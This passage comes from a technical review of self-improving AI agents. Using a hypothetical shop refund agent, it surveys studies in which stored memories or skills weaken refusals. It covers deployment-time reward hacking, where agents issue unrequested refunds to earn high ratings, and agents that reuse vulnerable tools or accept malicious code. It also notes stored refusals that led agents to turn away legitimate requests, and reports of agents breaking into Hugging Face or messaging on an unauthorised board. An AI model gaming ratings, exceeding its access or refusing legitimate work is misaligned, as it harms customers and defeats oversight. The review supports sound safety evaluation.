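3. It picks the configuration with the most expected improvement per unit of testing cost, and chooses whether to test it on 8, 22, 44 or all 89 tasks.
4. It corrects the result for memory features that have had little time to fill up.
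5. It removes any switch whose feature keeps showing no activity in the logs, then refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

Nobody can observe $\mu(c)$ directly, so the optimiser enforces the last constraint through its own uncertainty. If the model predicts a pass rate $m(c)$ with standard deviation $s(c)$, the configuration must satisfy

$$m(c) - z\,s(c) \geq R_0 - \delta$$

where a larger $z$ demands more confidence. Suppose the plain agent passes 17% of tasks and the owner will accept 15%. A configuration with a predicted rate of 18% and a standard deviation of 3 points fails at 90% confidence ($z = 1.28$), because $18 - 1.28 \times 3 \approx 14.2$. Sengupta and Wang call this a safety constraint, but it only guards against a lower score. A configuration that could delete a customer's files would pass if it solved enough tasks.

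The correction for empty memory treats the observed pass rate as a mixture. If $w$ is how full the memory is, from 0 to 1, then

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} = w\,p_{\mathrm{full}} + (1-w)\,p_{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad p_{\mathrm{full}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{obs}} - (1-w)\,p_{\mathrm{base}}}{w}$$

If the baseline is 15 tasks and an agent with a half-full memory solves 17, the estimate for a full memory is 19. Dividing by $w$ also doubles any effect of luck on the 17, and would multiply it by ten if the memory were one-tenth full.

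HARBOR's chosen configuration had two features, the memory index and the conversation compressor, and solved 17 tasks. That matches round B with fewer features and beats round D by five tasks. But the optimiser started with the results of the manual rounds, and round D was the worst of them. The memory index retrieved nothing, so only the compressor was active.

Five of HARBOR's proposals went through the full set of tasks and solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18, an average of 16.6. The runs that solved 15 and 19 were the two with inactive features, so they were effectively runs of the plain agent. Those two runs and the original baseline averaged 16.3, the same as the three runs with active features.

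Sengupta and Wang describe one complete search in detail, and it shows why the optimiser had so little information to guide it. The search made 19 evaluations, all on the same eight tasks. The plain agent solved none of them, and three quite different sets of features tied for the best result, solving two each. If an unchanged agent had a 17% chance of solving each task, it would solve two or more of the eight about 41% of the time. Sengupta and Wang acknowledge that a winning result at this scale can't be distinguished from luck.

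The optimiser's tracking of memory use was more useful than its search. The optimiser compares how often the harness writes to and reads from a store, and flags a feature that writes but never reads. This can reveal a disconnected memory after one run, whereas detecting a gain of a few points takes hundreds of tasks.

### How accuracy and cost change with the number of tools

The harness resends the tool list with every model call, and *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that the prompt grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools. Failed calls also lengthen the prompt, because the harness resends their errors with the rest of the history. The coding assistants Cursor and Cline cap the list at 40 tools to avoid filling the context window.

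The length of tool descriptions matters as well as their number. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. Tools in the benchmark from *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) average only about 100 tokens each, but the full list of more than 300 still takes 30,000. An agent that makes 11 tool calls during a task sends that list 12 times, or 360,000 tokens in all. At the prices Li and colleagues use, where repeated text costs a tenth as much, this costs the same as about 63,000 new tokens.

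ComplexMCP has 47 tasks in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, flights and share trading. A rule-based grader compares the final state of each application with the correct state and fails any run that makes an unintended change. Li and colleagues gave four models the tools they needed plus a growing number of irrelevant ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse when the list passed 300 tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected, which suggests long tool lists do less harm as models get better at using long contexts.

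An agent can handle a long list of tools and still be unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of any model and solved 26 of the 47 tasks in each of three runs, though not necessarily the same 26 each time. People solved about 94%. Many failures had nothing to do with choosing among tools. For example, agents assumed that a shopping cart was empty and paid for items left in it. GPT-5.1 often gave up after an error that another call could have fixed.

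### Whether search or better descriptions repair the loss

An obvious fix is to show the model only the tools that seem relevant. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that showing a model 100 candidates instead of 10 lowered its accuracy by 10 to 16 points and used ten times as many tokens. In *MCP-Zero* (2025), an agent describes the tool it needs and a search program finds it. On the APIBank benchmark, the first result was the right tool 91–97% of the time, and this method used 60–98% fewer tokens than listing every tool.

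APIBank tests whether the search finds the right tool for a request. In ComplexMCP, one tool often depends on another, and there search made the agents much worse:

| Tools the model sees | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 | Prompt length for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% | about 30,000 tokens |
| The 30 closest in meaning to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% | 3,544 tokens |
| The 60 closest in meaning to the request | 27.7% | 24.8% | 6,795 tokens |
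| A search tool that the model can use repeatedly | 36.9% | 25.5% | 334 tokens, plus search results |

In the benchmark, an agent may have to look up the recipient's number and unblock the contact before it can send a message. A request to send a message mentions neither step, so a search by meaning can miss both tools. With only 30 tools, Gemini's failed calls rose from 0.7 to 6.5 per task. The shop could have the same problem if it had to cancel a loyalty discount before paying a refund, because nothing in "my lamp arrived broken" suggests a loyalty tool. Li and colleagues used a small, general-purpose model to match requests with tools, and a better one might prevent some of these failures. A person who knows the procedure could also list the tools that are needed together.

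Another fix is to write clearer tool descriptions, which doesn't require hiding any tools. In a sample of 10,831 MCP servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found a 73% rate of repeated tool names and thousands of incorrect explanations of inputs. In controlled tests, changing the explanation of what a tool does had the largest effect on which tool the model picked (11.6%), followed by changing the description's accuracy (8.8%). The experiment didn't measure how many more tasks an agent would finish as a result.

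*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did measure success. In one example, an agent passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" to a tool that returns the year a scientific work came out, and failed. Given a new description specifying that the tool needs the full title, the agent passed the title of Newton's *Principia* and succeeded.

Guo and colleagues had an agent use real tools, recorded what worked, and had a strong model write better tool descriptions from those records. They then trained a small model to write similar descriptions. They gave it many of the records early in training and mostly withheld them later, so the trained model can improve the description of a tool that no agent has tried yet.

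With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on multi-step requests rose from 33.5% with the original descriptions to 44.6% with the trained rewriter. Prompting a model with general guidelines for good descriptions achieved most of that gain, reaching 41.5%. Rewriting made little difference on single-step requests, where success was 59.2% with the original descriptions, 60.7% with the trained rewriter and 61.6% with the prompted model. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports a similar result from a production system, where one rewrite by a language model captured most of the available improvement.

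In these tests, Guo and colleagues ran the correct tool at each step whatever the agent chose, so one wrong choice could not affect later steps. They stopped doing this when they added up to 150 extra tools. Accuracy still fell as the number of tools grew, but it fell 29% less with the rewritten descriptions. For example, a 20-point drop with the original descriptions would have been a drop of about 14 points with the rewritten ones.

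The rewriter sometimes has to guess, and Guo and colleagues warn that it may add limits that the real tool doesn't have. They did not measure how often this happens. If a new description wrongly limited refunds to whole euros, the shop's agent would start underpaying customers, and the payment service would accept those refunds without an error.

### What an agent learns from a failed task

A lesson in an agent's memory can mislead it just as an invented limit in a tool description can. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu (2026) tested agents that meet each task only once and have to learn as they go. Hu started from ACE, the method that builds a playbook of lessons.

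AppWorld's tasks resemble each other and reuse the same applications, so lessons from one task have a good chance of being useful in another. Hu tested two ways of giving the part of ACE that writes the playbook its own lasting memory, and neither reliably improved on ordinary ACE. With a smaller model, the extra memory led to a much larger playbook and worse results.

Hu then moved to Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied work in applications such as email, databases and course websites. Agents with ACE did not consistently beat agents that learned nothing on it. Hu could not tell why from the experiment, so he built an automated procedure to examine 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's files and records of the agents' actions. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and 35 also had evidence of a mistake by the agent. Because Hu chose tasks that agents often failed,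 the result does not show how common such defects are in Toolathlon as a whole.

For the other 39 tasks, the audit found a fault in the benchmark and no well-supported fault in the agent. On these tasks, an agent that writes a lesson about its own behaviour after each failure would have been correcting mistakes it had apparently not made.

One task in Terminal-Bench 2 shows how a flawed test could teach an agent a false lesson. The task asked for a faster database query, but its test also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. An agent could write a fast, correct query, fail the test, and save the lesson that its query was wrong. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, even though people and language models had checked it before release. In their tests on the repaired version, more than half of the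 failed attempts had run out of time. Extra time closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses using GPT-5.4, so the slower harness had seemed much less capable than it was.

An agent can also learn the wrong behavior from a passing score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, a tool returns a success message without saving the record, and the grader accepts that message as proof. In a telecom benchmark, the grader rewards agents for adding data to a suspended phone line and fails a corrected tool.

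Cases are hardest to learn from when both the agent and the test are wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as defective if the test requires something the instructions leave out, even when the agent's answer was also wrong for another reason. Suppose the shop's agent forgets to check for a second parcel, and the test also requires a refund that the returns policy forbids. If the agent learns to check for the parcel, it will still fail the test, so a gate that requires a higher score would reject a good lesson.

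Automated audits can help identify what is at fault, but they also make mistakes. When Buchanan and colleagues compared their auditing program's findings with the repairs made for the new version of Terminal-Bench, 57% of the tasks it flagged were repaired, and it flagged 71% of all repaired tasks. This comparison probably overstates the program's accuracy, because its findings influenced which tasks were repaired.

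### When additions help

Tools can help when they fill a gap in what an agent can do well. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) compared agents that could operate a computer only through its screen with agents that could also call tools. For most models, the tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps. But the agent also has to use the tools it has. In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents had a tool for tracing connections between files but didn't use it in 58% of attempts. They averaged 99.5% when they used it and 80.2% when they didn't, although part of that difference may come from the kinds of task in which they chose to use it.

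Adding the same tool or reference text can help one model and harm another. *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025) tested models of three sizes, either with tools they could call when needed or with retrieved reference text in every repair prompt.

| Model size | Neither | Tools when needed | Reference text every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 18.3% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
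| 30 billion parameters | 33.5% | 42.1% | 19.5% |
| 235 billion parameters | 53.5% | 55.8% | 58.1% |

Optional tools helped models of every size. Automatic text badly hurt the middle model but gave the largest one its best score. These results and the self-checker's failure on GPT-5.4 nano are good reasons to retest every addition when the model changes. A published gain on someone else's model is a reason to try a feature, but weak evidence that it will work.

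Memory helps most when tasks repeat, as they do for Amazon's loading-dock agent. Its value on unfamiliar tasks is much less certain. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents whose set of tools keeps changing. In those tests, GEPA and Meta-Harness improved performance on earlier tasks, but performance on new tasks dropped sharply. One remedy, proposed in *RIZZ* (2026), is to keep separate playbooks for different kinds of task and add a lesson to the shared playbook only after it has helped with several kinds.

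This evidence most supports testing every change before keeping it, because so many reasonable additions did nothing or did harm. The test has to include checking the logs, because a small set of tasks will rarely show whether a feature raises the score by two points, but the logs from one run can show that nothing ever reads the memory.

Some evidence also supports a fixed set. *EvoHarnessBench* found that an agent learned about as well, and in a quarter less time, when it saw only the tools each task required, even though the final test gave it all of them. But the ComplexMCP results show that leaving one necessary tool off such a list can make a task impossible. The case for automatic search is stronger than HARBOR's own results suggest when there are enough tasks to tell good configurations from lucky ones, as in the HarnessFlow experiments. The case for letting agents manage their own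 memory is weakest when the work is varied and the feedback is unreliable. In the shop, an agent can therefore reasonably keep its own notes on routine returns, but a person should read any lesson it draws from an unusual complaint that ended badly.

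## Whether safe behaviour survives changes to tools and memory

Notes on routine returns could make the shop's agent more reliable but less careful. Safe behaviour here means refusing harmful requests and doing no harm while carrying out ordinary ones. An update can weaken either behaviour even if nobody attacks the agent.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term misevolution for an agent's drift away from safe behaviour as it changes itself. They found this drift both in models that retrained themselves and in agents whose model never changed. In those agents, any loss of safety has to come from the memory, the tools or the code around the model.

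### Coding strategies that weakened refusals

SE-Agent is a coding agent that turns its past attempts at software problems into written strategies. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They then sent the model 160 requests for malicious code, first with no memory and then with the strategies in its prompt. In a third test, they added a warning that the memories were only for reference and that the agent must decide for itself.

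| | No memory | With strategies | With strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Refusals fell from 159 requests to 87, and successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 cases, the agent wrote some code, but not enough to count as a successful attack.

The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. With them, SE-Agent solved 60% of a 50-problem set, up from 46%. A gate that checked only coding performance would have kept them.

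The experiment has two weaknesses. The strategies went into the prompt for every request, whereas many agents retrieve only the entries that match the task. The prompt also became longer and included an instruction to learn from earlier successes, so the content of the strategies may not explain the whole drop. In a second test with a different memory system and model, Qwen2.5-72B, refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, though that model was much less safe to begin with.

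Automatic search had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, the workflow optimiser, to improve the same Qwen2.5-72B model's results on coding tasks. Accuracy on the validation tasks rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The workflow AFlow selected generated three answers and picked one. For harmful requests, it tended to pick the most complete answer, which was also the most dangerous.

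### The agent that learned to give refunds

The second memory experiment tested whether agents would copy whatever had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model three successful and three failed past interactions, the success rate for each kind of action, and a new request. In the customer-service cases, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90.

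One customer asks, "What is your exchange policy?" The agent should explain the policy, but it issues a refund that nobody requested. In a working agent, such a habit could develop as follows:

1. The agent grants a refund and the customer gives it a high rating.
2. The harness stores the interaction as a success.
3. Another customer asks about returns, and the harness retrieves the stored case because it looks similar.
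4. The model sees that refunds have the best record and issues another one.
5. The second customer also gives a high rating, which strengthens the record.

Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Stakes affected the result. Claude Sonnet 4 made the wrong choice in all ten service cases but in none of the finance cases. When a user reported a gunshot wound, it told them to call emergency services even though that advice had earned low ratings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing.

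None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without memory, but with memory, the number of unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's statement that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in more than 60% of cases is true of the average but not of those two models, which failed in 35% and 58% of cases respectively. Human judges disagreed with the automatic judge on at most two cases per model.

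Because people wrote these memories, the 40 cases show how models respond to a misleading record but not how often an agent would build one. Shao and colleagues therefore also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that started with no experience and stored its own interactions. They tested it with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it got much worse. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating.

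If the shop had last tested this agent at round 50, it would have missed the change. But the simulation is weak evidence about timing, because it was one run with ten test questions and a language model playing the customers. The feedback may also have pushed the agent towards bad conduct. The only rating instructions Shao and colleagues print are for a sales scenario, where the simulated customer is told to give high scores only to a seller who lies. If the service simulation used similar instructions, real customers' feedback might have a weaker effect.

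### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Its agents learned only from harmless tasks they had carried out, and retrieved only the three closest entries at each step. The researchers tested seven models on web browsing and simulated household work, and measured how often each agent carried out harmful instructions.

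Harmful behaviour rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks when the models had a memory built in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model on both web benchmarks, had its rate of harmful behaviour rise from 17% to 23% on one of them and from 30.1% to 39.0% on the household benchmark. Chance is very unlikely to explain increases in all 21 comparisons, even though they share models and tasks, but it could explain a single six-point rise.

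Zhao and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts could explain the result. They removed the retrieved experience and added extra detail to the system instructions until the prompt was equally long. This table gives the share of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out when they updated their memory as they worked:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Equally long prompt, no experience |
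|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the content of the experience must account for most of the rise. This makes it more plausible that the strategies themselves weakened Qwen3-Coder's refusals.

An agent that draws on a record of completed tasks probably becomes less safe because the record contains many examples of how to proceed and few of when to stop. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe and sorted them by cause. In some, the agent reused an action that had been harmless before but was dangerous in the new setting, such as lighting something in a house. In others, it followed a general routine for getting things done. Retrieving more entries made the agent less safe, even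 though each entry was harmless.

In a third group of cases, the agent had previously failed at harmful tasks because it got the output format wrong, and the stored examples taught it the right format. This group made up 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's newly unsafe cases in the household tests, but only 9% in the web tests. The agent had become more capable rather than less cautious, so counting only successful attacks would make the original agent look more careful than it was.

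The agents' harmful behaviour rose early and stayed high as they gained more experience, and it continued to get worse in runs of more than 800 steps.

### Tools that agents write and tools they find

Shao and colleagues report that, in their tool experiments, agents made and reused vulnerable tools in "over 76%" of cases and failed to reject malicious outside tools "nearly 93%" of the time, though both figures need explanation.

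The first comes from 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a known type of software flaw. In one pair, the agent unpacks an ordinary archive and may save its unpacking code as a tool. It then must unpack a second archive that might write files outside the intended folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

GPT-4o had the worst result of the eight models and was unsafe in 19 of the 25 cases, or 76%. The best model was unsafe in 56%, and the average was 65.5%. That average includes 34.5% of cases in which the saved tool itself was vulnerable and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

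This agent was told that it would be rewarded for creating helpful tools, and its instructions did not mention security. Shao and colleagues also did not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code for the second task. Models write insecure code from scratch too, so the experiment can't show how much of the danger comes from saving and reusing tools.

Some of their extra examples show a danger specific to reuse. In one, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A scan for faulty code could miss this because the tool worked as designed and the problem was where the agent used it.

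For the second figure, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave them 371 test samples. They asked six models to package each project as a tool. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the samples, so the headline figure of nearly 93% is the lowest failure rate among the six. GPT-4o refused only one sample, and the average failure rate was about 97%.

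However, Shao and colleagues had told the models to read mainly the project's readme file and to use the code only for reference. When they told the models to refuse unsafe projects, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.5%. The original result therefore describes agents that were told to package software and had little reason to inspect it. It shows how easily an agent that installs outside tools could become dangerous in a single update, but it isn't evidence of drift, because the agents had not changed before the test.

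### What happened with later models

Most of the models in the 2025 experiments have since been replaced. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models available by the end of January 2026. Several of these researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is a useful update but not an independent replication.

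The next table compares successive models from three companies on the 40 memory cases. Each entry is the number of unsafe answers out of ten. The 2025 figures come from a single run by Shao and colleagues.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
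| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Claude improved from 23 unsafe answers to none, Gemini improved mainly in finance, and GPT got worse in sales, so newer models are not reliably safer on this test. All the other models in the 2026 test gave unsafe answers in at least nine of the ten service cases.

The sales results are harder to interpret because, even without memory, every newer model except Claude gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of those cases, whereas the 2025 models had given none. Memory made the newer models worse, but it wasn't the only cause of their unsafe answers. The service cases show the effect of memory more clearly, because nine of the ten models that failed with memory had made no mistakes without it.

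Memory may still make Claude less safe, despite its perfect score on the 40 cases. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it became more willing to follow harmful instructions. The 40 cases test whether a model will chase good ratings, and a model that doesn't can still develop a habit of completing whatever it is asked to do.

Claude also did worse on tools. It reused a saved tool unsafely in 40% of the 25 cases, and rates across all models ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. All 11 models accepted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects. Liu and colleagues report that these failure rates were zero before self-improvement, but that comparison adds little because an agent with no saved tools can't fail by reusing one.

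#### A contrary result from a forum for agents

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents take part for 48 hours in Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that keeps their core instructions in a file they can edit. The researchers then took one agent's rewritten file, gave it to agents with four different models, and tested each with 30 planted instructions.

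The number of successful attacks fell for every model. The largest drop was from 16 to 10, for Qwen3-32B, and the smallest drops were of one attack each. The results support the idea that self-modification can preserve or improve safety, but all four results depend on one rewritten file.

The forum's content probably explains the improvement. Of its 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks. An agent that reads many warnings may become more suspicious, just as one that reads many completed tasks may become more willing to act. The experiment measured only resistance to planted instructions, not whether the agents still refused harmful requests from their own users or had started to refuse legitimate ones.

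### Harm saved as a skill

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent that has done something harmful on request will later do it without being asked. Suppose an employee tells the shop's agent to copy customers' addresses to a private account whenever it prepares the weekly sales report. The agent saves the routine as a skill. A month later, a colleague asks only for the report, and the agent copies the addresses again.

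Each of the benchmark's 25 episodes has 21 tasks. The agent alternates between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three related harmless ones, and the harness updates its skills after each group. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session that keeps only the skills. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent harness and a method for improving skills.

The harm recurs only if the agent writes an unsafe skill, retrieves it later and then follows it. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15, or 14 according to a second judge. In the worst combination, the agent caused harm in 30.7% of the final tasks, while the rate stayed close to zero for agents that saved no skills.

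Usefulness was again a poor guide to safety. Saving skills helped agents with harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also made them more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17 combinations.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm needed a malicious request at the start. They conclude that the risk comes from skill improvement itself, but this control experiment suggests a narrower conclusion. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results compare harnesses and methods but not models.

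This finding is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' because the two studies measure different failures. Harmless experience made agents more likely to obey a harmful request but rarely made them cause harm during a harmless task. In the shop, ordinary experience could therefore weaken the agent's refusal to pay a stranger who asks for someone else's refund, while an unprompted leak of customer data is more likely to start with a bad request.

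A few malicious tasks may be enough to raise the rate of harm. In a separate test of two combinations, the rate rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three, but only to 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting rate is much higher than the 1.5% average in the main control, and Mao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Deliberately contaminating an agent's memory is a different problem from drift. *Zombie Agents* found that hostile content an agent saves in one session can influence its behaviour in later sessions.

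### Warnings, stored refusals and their cost

Most of the safeguards that Shao and colleagues tested were changes to prompts. A warning that memories are only for reference lowered the average rate of unsafe answers in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent still solved 60% of its test problems. They also proposed two checks on self-written tools but did not test them. The first scans a tool for flaws before the agent saves it, and the second uses another model to judge whether the tool is safe in each new setting. For deployment, they also recommend sandboxes, logs, rollback and human approval.

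Similar warnings gave mixed results on the newer models. In the sales cases, the warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from ten to none, but two other models got worse. In the service cases, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers stayed unsafe. The effect of a reminder to check outside code also varied by model. The share of malicious projects accepted fell from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, also found that fixed prompt warnings were insufficient when an agent's memory accumulates misleading material.

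Another option is to let the agent remember its refusals. Zhao and colleagues mixed harmful tasks into an agent's experience and controlled what it stored about them. The agent became steadily less safe when it stored only examples of carrying out those tasks, but harmful behaviour rose much less when it stored refusals, with or without those examples. With refusals stored, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started refusing them. In the shop, such an agent might turn away an honest customer whose complaint resembled a past fraud.

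A gate should therefore count a rise in refusals as an improvement only if the agent still accepts legitimate requests that look suspicious. Stored refusals may also be lost over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a memory system that ranks entries only by how much they help with tasks may gradually drop safety rules that seldom seem relevant. This warning is based on reasoning about how such systems work, not on measurements, but it fits the pattern of updates that raise performance and lower safety.

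SafeEvolve, a system from Mao and colleagues, checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. It cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve useful steps had 5.3% harm and 52.0% success. SecureClaw, an existing set of rule-based protections, had 4.7% harm and 60.0% success. The difference in harm between those two is one task out of 150, so it means little. The result suggests that fixed rules can achieve much of the same protection without a system that rewrites skills.

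### What an approval of the original agent covers

Zhao and colleagues write the output of an agent with memory as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the task, $M(x)$ is what the harness retrieves from memory for that task, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. An approval based on tests of the original agent covers the outputs it gave with its original memory. When the memory changes, the model receives a different input for the same request, and its answer can change even though $\theta$ is the same. The same goes for a new tool, which changes both the model's context and the actions open to it.

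Without memory, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered all ten service cases safely. With the misleading memory, GPT-5.2 answered all ten unsafely, while Claude still answered them all safely. Testing only the original agents would not have revealed this difference.

Approval of the original agent is still useful because it shows that the model can refuse and gives later tests a baseline. Limits enforced outside the agent, such as the payment service's €50 cap, also still apply as long as no update can change them.

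The shop can't assume the same about anything that depends on the model's judgement, such as asking for evidence or refusing to discuss another customer's order. When it approves those habits, the shop should record which memory and tools the agent had during the tests, and repeat the tests when either changes. If the agent writes to its memory after every conversation, the shop can't run the full tests after every note. It could instead test at regular intervals and after unusual events, such as a large refund followed by a perfect rating, with strict limits enforced outside the agent on what it can do in between.

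## Whether people can follow and reverse what changes

Suppose the shop's regular tests show that its agent has started paying refunds to strangers. Someone now has to answer five questions to find the change responsible and undo it.

| Question | What the shop needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| What may the agent use? | The current list of approved tools, memory stores and limits |
| What can it reach? | A list of its passwords and network connections, and trial calls that ought to fail |
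| Who or what changed that? | A log that names the person, optimiser or agent behind each update |
| On what evidence? | The complaints that prompted the update and its test results |
| How can the shop undo it? | The previous version, and links to everything built on the update |

Records can't fully show what an agent can reach, because nobody writes down access they don't know about. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. A list of approved tools would not have included that board. Chen and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to trace how information moves through a system, even when the problem isn't self-improvement.

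### The records an overseer needs

The simplest record is a numbered copy of the configuration, saved after every update. It should include each tool's full description and schema, because an outside server can reword a description without changing the tool's name. It should also include the rules on who may read, write to or delete from each memory store.

Each memory entry and skill needs a record of its origin. *MemShift* (2026) limits that record to what a program needs to detect an outdated entry: how many events each source contained, which version of a definition the entry relied on, and who or what wrote it. Suppose the shop's agent notes that a customer is a frequent returner. The record would contain the number of past orders, the version of the shop's rule for "frequent", and the agent's name. If the customer orders again or the shop changes its rule, the note is due for review.

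Detecting an outdated entry is only part of the job. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a taxonomy of how safety can change as systems improve themselves, recommend linking every accepted update to its source, the test evidence, the verifier, any change in permissions and everything that depends on it. For a refund skill, the shop's record might contain:

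- **Version:** skill 7, version 2, written by the agent on 4 May
- **Source:** lesson 3, which the agent drew from notes 12 and 15
- **Evidence:** the test complaints, the results and the version of the gate
- **Permissions:** no change
- **Dependants:** skill 9, which calls skill 7

The links to a skill's sources show why the agent has it, and the links to its dependants show what else to check if the skill turns out to be bad.

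Few developers seem to keep even basic records. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, while 53% said they restricted what the agents could access. The sample isn't representative of all developers, and the answers rely on memory.

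### Why deleting a note may not be enough

In the earlier example, a customer wrongly claimed that banks require shops to pay refunds within 24 hours. The agent saved the claim as note 12, drew a lesson from it and turned the lesson into a skill that pays such customers at once. A manager later finds the note and deletes it. The skill has its own instructions and never looks up the note, so the agent keeps paying.

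Agents write many memories derived from earlier material. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Models also write new memories from old ones, so a false claim can spread without anyone repeating it. Deleted text may also survive. The same paper found that version 2.2.1 of the memory product mem0 copies a deleted memory's text into a history table.

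*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent can still reveal after a message is deleted. The researchers gave an agent a made-up secret code, built a summary that copied the conversation, deleted the original message and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered correctly in about two thirds of cases, but never in matched tests where it hadn't seen the code. When the researchers stored only the separate parts of a code and the rule for joining them, three models reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases.

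The failures in the other third of the first test are not reassuring, because the information usually remained in the summary and the scoring program could count a reply as a failure for giving the code in the wrong format. When Saleh and colleagues also deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, the model recovered no codes. Their benchmark had a complete record of where each summary came from, which a working agent may not have.

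#### Withdrawing and rebuilding what came from the note

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat memory as a graph, with an arrow from each item to anything the agent produced from it. If $F$ is the set of bad items, the affected set is

$$C(F) = \mathrm{Reach}(F)$$

which contains $F$ and everything that the arrows lead to from it. In the shop, this is note 12, lesson 3, skill 7 and skill 9. The repair works as follows:

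1. The system stops the agent from using any item in $C(F)$.
2. It looks for sources that remain valid. Lesson 3 also drew on note 15, an honest complaint about a slow refund.
3. It chooses which items to rebuild from those sources. The new lesson might be to tell customers when their refund will arrive.
4. It tests each replacement and puts it into use only if it passes and the repaired items it depends on have passed too.

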